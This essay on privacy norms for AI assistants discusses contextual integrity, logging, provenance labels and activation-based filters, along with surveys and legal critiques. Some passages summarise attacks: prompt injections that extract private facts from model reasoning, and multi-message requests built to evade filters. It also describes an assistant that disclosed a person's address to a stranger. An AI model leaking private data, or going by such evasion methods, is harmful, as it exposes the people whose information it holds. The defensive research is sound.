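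Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and this text can expose private information even though it is easy to mistake for hidden calculation. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues found that the reasoning often contains private facts that the answer leaves out. Attackers could extract these facts with prompt injections, and the models sometimes included them in the answer by accident. When the researchers had models reason for longer, the final answers became more cautious but the reasoning revealed more. CIMemories found that models revealed less when they reasoned first, but it scored only the final message and so did not count leaks in the reasoning.

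Whether private facts in reasoning text count as a disclosure depends on who can read the text. If it stays with a provider that already holds the same facts, little has changed. But if an app shows it to someone else or stores it in a workplace log, new readers can see information that the model correctly kept out of its answer. An assistant should therefore check its reasoning text as carefully as it would check a message before letting anyone new see it.

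### Recording what was sent

The simplest remedy is a log of everything the assistant sends, including the contents of tool calls and the permission it relied on. Ordinary software should write the log, because a model's own account may be wrong. Even the times of the buyer's visit to Robb's building come from a summary that Muse wrote. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the recorded tool calls revealed every exact copy of a protected fact, but the models' prose did not. A similar record of what Muse had read, and how it got access, might have settled the dispute with Aten in minutes.

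A log can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger, and few users would read thousands of entries. To prevent a disclosure, a program has to inspect the message before it is sent. Meta's Sentinel runs early enough to do this, since Axios reported that it can block an action that Muse proposes. Robb's address was still sent, which suggests that the rule a check applies matters more than when it runs.

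A complete log would also collect a user's most sensitive disclosures in one place, where a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. Keeping the log on the user's own device would reduce this danger, and an entry such as "home address sent to buyer" would often be informative enough without the address.

### Labels that follow the data

A log records where information went but may not record where it came from. In a footnote to her 2019 article, Nissenbaum mentions a project with Sebastian Benthall, Anupam Datta and Michael Tschantz to add "origin" to contextual integrity, for cases where the type of information no longer provides enough protection. A rule about origin can work even when nobody knows what the data means. For example, an office could forbid its heating company to pass on anything derived from motion sensors. The rule would cover a prediction about an employee's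 health even if no one had foreseen it when the office made the rule.

Dong and colleagues designed a program that applies such rules to tool calls. Each protected fact carries a label stating its source and permitted uses. Before a call runs, the program decides whether to allow it on the basis of five things:

allow(source, fact, purpose, destination, field)

The field is the place in the tool call where the fact would appear. This list overlaps with Nissenbaum's parameters but also includes purpose, which is close to the sixth parameter Datta wanted. The list has no separate entry for the data subject, so a personal assistant that holds information about its user's friends would need one.

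The program can follow some inferences. Suppose a rule turns an income of $175,000 into the category "premium", and the customer has agreed to the use of their income for a loan but not for marketing. The program would block a marketing message containing the word "premium", even though the income itself doesn't appear.

In a small check on invented data, the program blocked all 12 calls that copied a prohibited profile. In another set of 12, it blocked the nine that broke the rules and allowed the three that followed them. This confirms that the program works as designed on simple cases, but the researchers replayed prepared calls, gave every fact a complete label and did not test the program in a working assistant. The program can't recognise every paraphrase, so a model that wrote "earns well into six figures" might not be blocked.

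Labels would help protect the information about the miscarriage if the assistant saved "told in confidence" with it in memory. They become harder to manage when an assistant combines many sources. A summary of 200 emails could inherit restrictions from all of them. A strict program would then let the user share almost nothing, while a lenient one would drop some labels and might drop the wrong one. Once a model has been trained on the data, there is no separate fact to label, so restrictions based on origin have to apply before the data enters the training set.

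### Filters that read a model's activations

Another approach examines the calculations themselves. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, used these numbers to detect people trying to extract information they had no right to. They collected activations from hostile and harmless requests and trained a simple classifier to find a direction that separated the two. For each new request, the filter calculates:

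score = *w* · *a*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction the classifier learned, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means the request resembles the hostile ones, and the filter stops the model before it answers.

A patient attacker can spread a request over many innocent-looking messages. The filter therefore also measures how the activations change from one message to the next, and adds up the changes that point in the hostile direction. The intermediate steps cancel out:

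(*a*₁ − *a*₀) · *w* + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) · *w* + … + (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁) · *w* = (*a*ₜ − *a*₀) · *w*

The total shows how far the conversation has moved in that direction since it began, even if no single message moved it much.

Das and Fioretto trained this version on half of a set of 160 conversations about insurance, 80 hostile and 80 harmless, and tested it on the other half. They compared it with Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter from Meta, and with the firewalls that Abdelnabi and colleagues designed for assistants that deal with other agents.

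| Filter | Hostile conversations missed | Harmless conversations obstructed | Delay per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroFilter | 0% | Few or none | 0.06 milliseconds |
| Firewalls | 2.5% | 100% | 2.82 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% | 0.38 seconds |

The firewalls did so badly with harmless conversations because they removed facts the assistant needed to complete the task. NeuroFilter is much faster because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. It also detected attacks in styles it had not seen in training, though it needed up to seven messages to identify some of them. On a more varied test, in which attackers split forbidden requests into harmless-looking pieces, its accuracy exceeded 80% after three messages and peaked above 90%.

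The filter's internal directions offer some support for Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on context. The direction for insurance conversations was almost unrelated to the one for scheduling, though this may be partly because the two sets of examples used different vocabulary. A filter trained on harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance cases. Either way, developers would have to train a separate filter for each setting, using examples already labelled as appropriate or inappropriate. They may also have to retrain each filter whenever they update the model, because the filters were less accurate on a later version of the same model.

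NeuroFilter also requires access to the model's activations, which providers have but users of commercial assistants generally don't. A user would have to trust the provider that the filter was running and had learned reasonable norms. The filter also detects the intent of the person asking and doesn't examine what the assistant sends. An honest buyer who asks where to collect a keyboard has no hostile intent, so the filter would have had nothing to detect when Muse gave him Robb's address.

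## Who decides what is appropriate when norms are new or disputed?

Suppose Ana's assistant asks Ben's assistant whether Ben is free Friday evening. Ben's assistant checks his calendar and replies that he is. Both assistants log the exchange, so all five parameters are known. Ben is annoyed, because he had planned to stay home and tell Ana he was busy. Whether his assistant did anything wrong depends on which norm applies. A secretary normally tells a caller when the boss is free, but a friend usually answers for himself and can be vague about it.

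Under Nissenbaum's procedure, an evaluator has to find the norm that governs the exchange. Her critics argue that several norms may apply, or none, and that her theory gives the evaluator no reliable way to choose.

### Disagreement among careful analysts

The sociologist James Rule made the most general criticism in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019). In a passage that Diamantis quotes, he argued that even conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion. This is partly because people who understand words such as "justice" and "democracy" still disagree about what they require. Birnhack made a similar complaint in 2011, then proposed control as the value to guide the analysis.

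Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, uses American healthcare to show how analysts can disagree about a context's purposes. Nissenbaum's list of healthcare's purposes is about patients' health, but much of the American system runs as a market, so another analyst could list fast diagnosis and getting new drugs on sale quickly. If an assistant forwarded a patient's symptoms to a drug company, that might be inappropriate under Nissenbaum's list but appropriate under the other.

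Rule's criticism matters most in disputed cases, where it is a practical problem for designers because they have to choose one default for an assistant even when careful people disagree. It doesn't affect clear cases. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that a dermatologist's receptionist should receive a patient's messages about a divorce.

### Comparing the Web to a library

Nissenbaum once argued that companies should treat people's Web searches as confidentially as librarians treat borrowing records, since people use both the Web and libraries to look for knowledge. Prégent calls this comparison invalid. On Nissenbaum's own account, library norms are legitimate because they developed in libraries and serve the purposes of libraries, so they lose that justification when an evaluator applies them elsewhere. The result can also depend on which comparison the evaluator chooses. The Web also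 resembles newspapers, television and the Yellow Pages, whose norms favour open access. An evaluator who started from those norms might see nothing unusual in what search companies do.

Norms can conflict even inside a library. American librarians' professional code, the Library Bill of Rights, supports strict confidentiality, but after the September 2001 attacks the USA Patriot Act let the government obtain borrowing records. Nissenbaum thought confidentiality should prevail. Prégent points out that someone more worried about security could have chosen the Act instead.

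Under Nissenbaum's 2019 revision, an evaluator can skip the comparison and directly consider the interests, values and purposes at stake. For Ben's calendar, the evaluator would ask how the reply affects Ben, Ana and their friendship, without comparing the case to secretaries. The reply saves them a few messages, but it also removes the small excuses that let friends turn each other down without giving offence.

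Prégent doubts that this evaluation can rescue the theory. The original procedure begins it only when a practice departs from an older norm, and a badly chosen comparison can hide the departure. Socially disruptive technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, cause a deeper problem because they change a context's values along with its norms. Until new values settle, an evaluator has no stable standard to judge by, so Prégent concludes that contextual integrity can assess these technologies only in retrospect. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (Van de Poel, 2022) similarly warns that the theory's conservatism may be a problem when new kinds of moral issue arise.

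In theory, Nissenbaum's revision deals with the hidden departures, because it lets an evaluator examine any practice directly. The argument about disruption is stronger, but few of an assistant's tasks are that disruptive. A clinic's purpose is still to treat patients when software books the appointment, so an evaluator can still ask whether a disclosure helps with treatment. Friendship might change more if assistants handled most of the contact between friends, and nobody yet knows what friends would then expect of each other.

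### People the norms leave out

McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, object that people don't have equal influence over norms. The most privileged members of a group often set them, and designers who build a system around those norms may overlook everyone else. McDonald and Forte are most concerned about people who are both more likely to suffer privacy violations and more badly harmed by them, such as survivors of domestic abuse, immigrants and people with HIV.

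They also warn against treating behaviour as agreement. People who bank on a public computer may understand the risk but have no convenient alternative. Some AI users are in a similar position. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise unfinished research by Lili Dudas and colleagues, who found that young people in Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia sometimes have to share ChatGPT accounts for practical or financial reasons, even though this puts their sensitive questions at risk. An evaluator who only counted shared accounts could wrongly infer a norm of openness among people who lack the money for separate accounts.

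Nissenbaum presumes in favor of existing norms but allows that presumption to be overturned, so an evaluator can reject a norm that endangers abuse survivors, however many people accept it. But the evaluator has to know that the survivors exist. If 2% of users are hiding from someone, and all of them object to a rule for sharing addresses, a survey could still show 98% approval. McDonald and Forte propose making vulnerability a central concept in privacy theory. For an assistant, this could mean checking how each default would affect the people it might hurt most.

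### A neutral judge and a well-funded company

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, considers what would happen if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal standard. To give the theory its best chance, Diamantis assumes that judges are neutral and apply it as faithfully as they can. The argument has six steps:

1. Judges have to weigh many values, including freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, with no ranking among them. Most cases will therefore have a defensible argument on each side.
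2. The parties will describe the context differently. A user may say that searching Google is like visiting a library, while Google says that it sells a service to consumers and advertisers.
3. This uncertainty helps the side with better lawyers and experts, which is usually the company. Companies also write the privacy policies that a judge may use as evidence of what people expected.
4. A company can change its practices so gradually that no single change provokes a lawsuit. People get used to each change, and it becomes the new norm.
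5. Mistaken rulings last longer when they favour companies. A company that loses can try again with a slightly different practice, but once it wins, people adjust their expectations to the result.
6. Earlier rulings give later judges little guidance, because a decision about one context may not apply to another.

Diamantis concludes that the theory would gradually shrink the privacy it was meant to protect. Even comparing Google to a library, which seems to help users, could work against them. Diamantis had to hand over a driving licence to get a child's library card, so Google's lawyers could argue that it may also demand one before anyone searches.

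The fifth step works even if judges seldom make mistakes. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly allowing an inappropriate practice, and the company returns with a new version after each defeat. If the cases are independent, the chance that it wins at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Diamantis claims that the theory offers no way to restore a norm after such a win. This overstates the problem, because the presumption for existing norms is rebuttable, so a later court could condemn a practice that everyone had grown used to. But someone would have to bring the case, and Diamantis notes that most privacy statutes don't let individuals sue. Nissenbaum's answer to gradual change is weaker. In a passage from her 2010 book that Diamantis quotes, she admitted that her framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but hoped that established social structures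 would resist them.

Other legal standards may also shift over time. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that privacy law already permits whatever people will tolerate, because its threshold for rejecting new intrusions keeps moving. Diamantis makes a prediction about courts rather than studying their decisions, and also acknowledges that every rival theory might do worse.

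To repair the theory, Diamantis suggests that courts could always describe the context from one party's point of view, such as the consumer's, or rank the values they have to weigh. They could also ban certain practices outright, however accustomed to them people become. Diamantis doubts that the repaired theory would still be contextual integrity, but outright bans seem compatible with it, since Nissenbaum already lets ethical and political values override a norm. Bans would also suit assistants, because a program can enforce a rule such as "never send health information to advertisers" without working out the context.

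### Context gaming

Companies can also influence the standard people judge them by, without going to court. Noah Apthorpe calls this context gaming. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary of his talk at the 2026 symposium, a company shapes users' expectations, or exploits cues about the setting, so that a questionable flow seems acceptable. It may use dark patterns, designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Ben's provider, for example, could turn on calendar sharing for everyone and describe it as what friends do. After a year, people might well expect a friend's assistant to answer, and an evaluator who consulted only their expectations would find nothing wrong.

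Apthorpe's remedy is to apply data minimisation as well. Ana only needs a yes or no about one evening, so an assistant that sent her Ben's calendar for the month would fail this test even if people had come to expect it. But companies can also manipulate data minimisation by defining the purpose so broadly that almost anything seems necessary. If the purpose were "helping friends spend more time together", a month of appointments might seem necessary. Checking people's expectations would then expose the problem, since few would expect a friend to see their medical appointments.

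Apthorpe regards the weaknesses of contextual integrity and data minimisation as largely independent, so each test can catch problems the other misses. He used Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven advertising to show how the two can give different results. Combining them is less reliable when one company controls the settings, the marketing and the stated purpose, because it can manipulate both tests. Requiring every disclosure to pass both would also block harmless ones, such as most of the news in a letter to a grandmother. Investigating a disclosure that fails only one test would be more sensible than automatically forbidding it.

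### What people say about chatbot data

Researchers can ask people directly what they expect instead of relying on companies' accounts. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each user read 30 short descriptions of an organisation receiving their ChatGPT conversations. A computer varied the recipient, its location, its purpose and the subject of the conversations. It also varied what the user knew or had agreed to, and whether the conversations had been anonymised or had identifying details removed.

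On average, respondents rated the appropriateness of these uses at 37.6 out of 100 and their own concern at 67.3. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, whether it was in the United States or China, or whether it wanted the conversations for research or advertising. Only these changes had significant effects:

| Change to the description | Appropriateness | Concern |
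|---|---|---|
| The user did not know about the collection, instead of consenting in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Identifying details remained | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations were not anonymous | −1.4 | No significant effect |

These effects are small. When an American hospital used the conversations to improve people's experience of AI, with every safeguard in place, the estimated rating for appropriateness was 41.4. Without any of the safeguards, it would be:

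41.4 − 4.2 − 2.0 − 1.4 = 33.8

The safeguards made the sharing less unpopular, but the average respondent still did not find it appropriate.

Tran and colleagues emphasise asking for consent in advance. But when the user knew about the collection and nobody had asked for consent, concern was only 0.2 points higher than with consent, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Respondents seem to have objected to secret collection, and there is little evidence in the survey that they valued making the decision themselves.

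Respondents also disagreed widely about appropriateness. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, was 31.3, compared with about 29 if the ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Since the details of the descriptions barely changed the average rating, most of the spread must have come from differences between respondents or from inconsistent answers.

The finding that the recipient had no effect fits poorly with contextual integrity, and it contrasts with Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that people object most to data brokers. Respondents may have objected to any outsider receiving their conversations. The random combinations produced odd cases, such as a hospital fighting terrorism, which people may have rated without much thought. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real effects, especially of location and the subject of the conversations.

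Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo's 2026 survey, which covered 500 people and 96 scenarios involving language models, began from the assumption that judgements vary. *Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions* (Gumusel, 2025) had proposed imagining that each privacy decision creates a parallel universe, so that an analyst considers a range of outcomes for different users and circumstances. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, the survey answers varied substantially between individuals and contexts, and perceived appropriateness was the strongest influence on how people evaluated privacy.

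That result fits Nissenbaum's definition of privacy, but only weakly supports it, because respondents may have treated appropriateness and privacy as nearly the same question. The researchers also ran more than 1.2 million simulations from their statistical model, which show the range of answers the model predicts but don't add any respondents. The summary gives no rate of agreement for individual scenarios, which a designer would need to know because a default can work well if 90% of people agree, but not if they are evenly split.

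### When is a majority view a norm?

Even near-unanimous survey answers may not reveal a norm. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm partly because they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to do so too. Tran and colleagues found that respondents were generally unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. This is a preference about their own accounts. To find out whether there is a norm, the researchers would also have to ask whether it is wrong for other people to connect inboxes full of their friends' messages.

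People may also accept a practice because they have no choice. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider suggest this was true of the high-school students who seemed comfortable with software their schools made them use. But in Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey about AI inferences and predictions, people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy found the information flows less appropriate.

Once a practice becomes a norm, refusing to take part can reveal something. Suppose 80% of people let their assistants say which evenings they are free. At first, Ben can opt out without anyone thinking much of it. Later, when his friends expect an answer, his assistant's silence suggests that he is avoiding them, so he may turn on sharing to spare himself an awkward explanation. A survey would then count him as willing, even though the provider's default helped create the pressure.

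### Who should write the defaults?

Somebody has to choose a setting for Ben's assistant before any norm exists. These are the main candidates:

| Rule-maker | Who tends to gain | How mistakes are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider, and users whose interests match its own | Software updates, if the provider recognises the mistake |
| Legislators and courts | People the law protects, or groups with enough money to influence it | Amendments, appeals and new cases |
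| Professional body | Clients, and the profession's reputation | Complaints, discipline and revised codes |
| Public survey | The majority | New surveys, if someone acts on the results |

Providers can correct mistakes fastest. OpenAI changed its criteria for contacting the police within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, while a legislature might have taken years. But OpenAI acted under intense public pressure, which an assistant wrongly revealing someone's free evenings would not attract. A provider may also profit from a default that reveals too much, since an assistant that answers everyone seems more useful.

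Legislators can bind every provider and protect people who never change their settings, so law is the best source of minimum rules, such as a ban on passing health information to advertisers. But the Patriot Act shows that a law can also weaken a protective norm, and no legislature could write a sensible rule for every message between friends.

Professional bodies know their own contexts well. Nissenbaum notes that for centuries doctors have sworn to keep patients' secrets. An assistant that works for a clinic could follow medical confidentiality rules, and a disciplinary body could hold the doctors who use it responsible. Friends and people selling second-hand goods have no professional body to set or enforce such rules.

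Surveys can show when a provider's default differs from what people want, but the majority's answers can outweigh those of the people with the most to lose. Surveys could also cover who should make the rules. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* describes a survey of connected-device owners that included questions about where norms come from and how people take part in setting them. Such questions could reveal that users accept a default but resent having had no say in it.

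For Ben's calendar, the provider will probably set the default, because no law or profession covers the case in any detail. The provider should start with the stricter setting, where the assistant asks Ben before answering. If that is too cautious, he will notice the extra prompts and can change the setting the same day, whereas he may never find out that the assistant has answered too freely. For an invitation on Friday evening, the worst result of asking first is that Ana waits a little longer for a reply.
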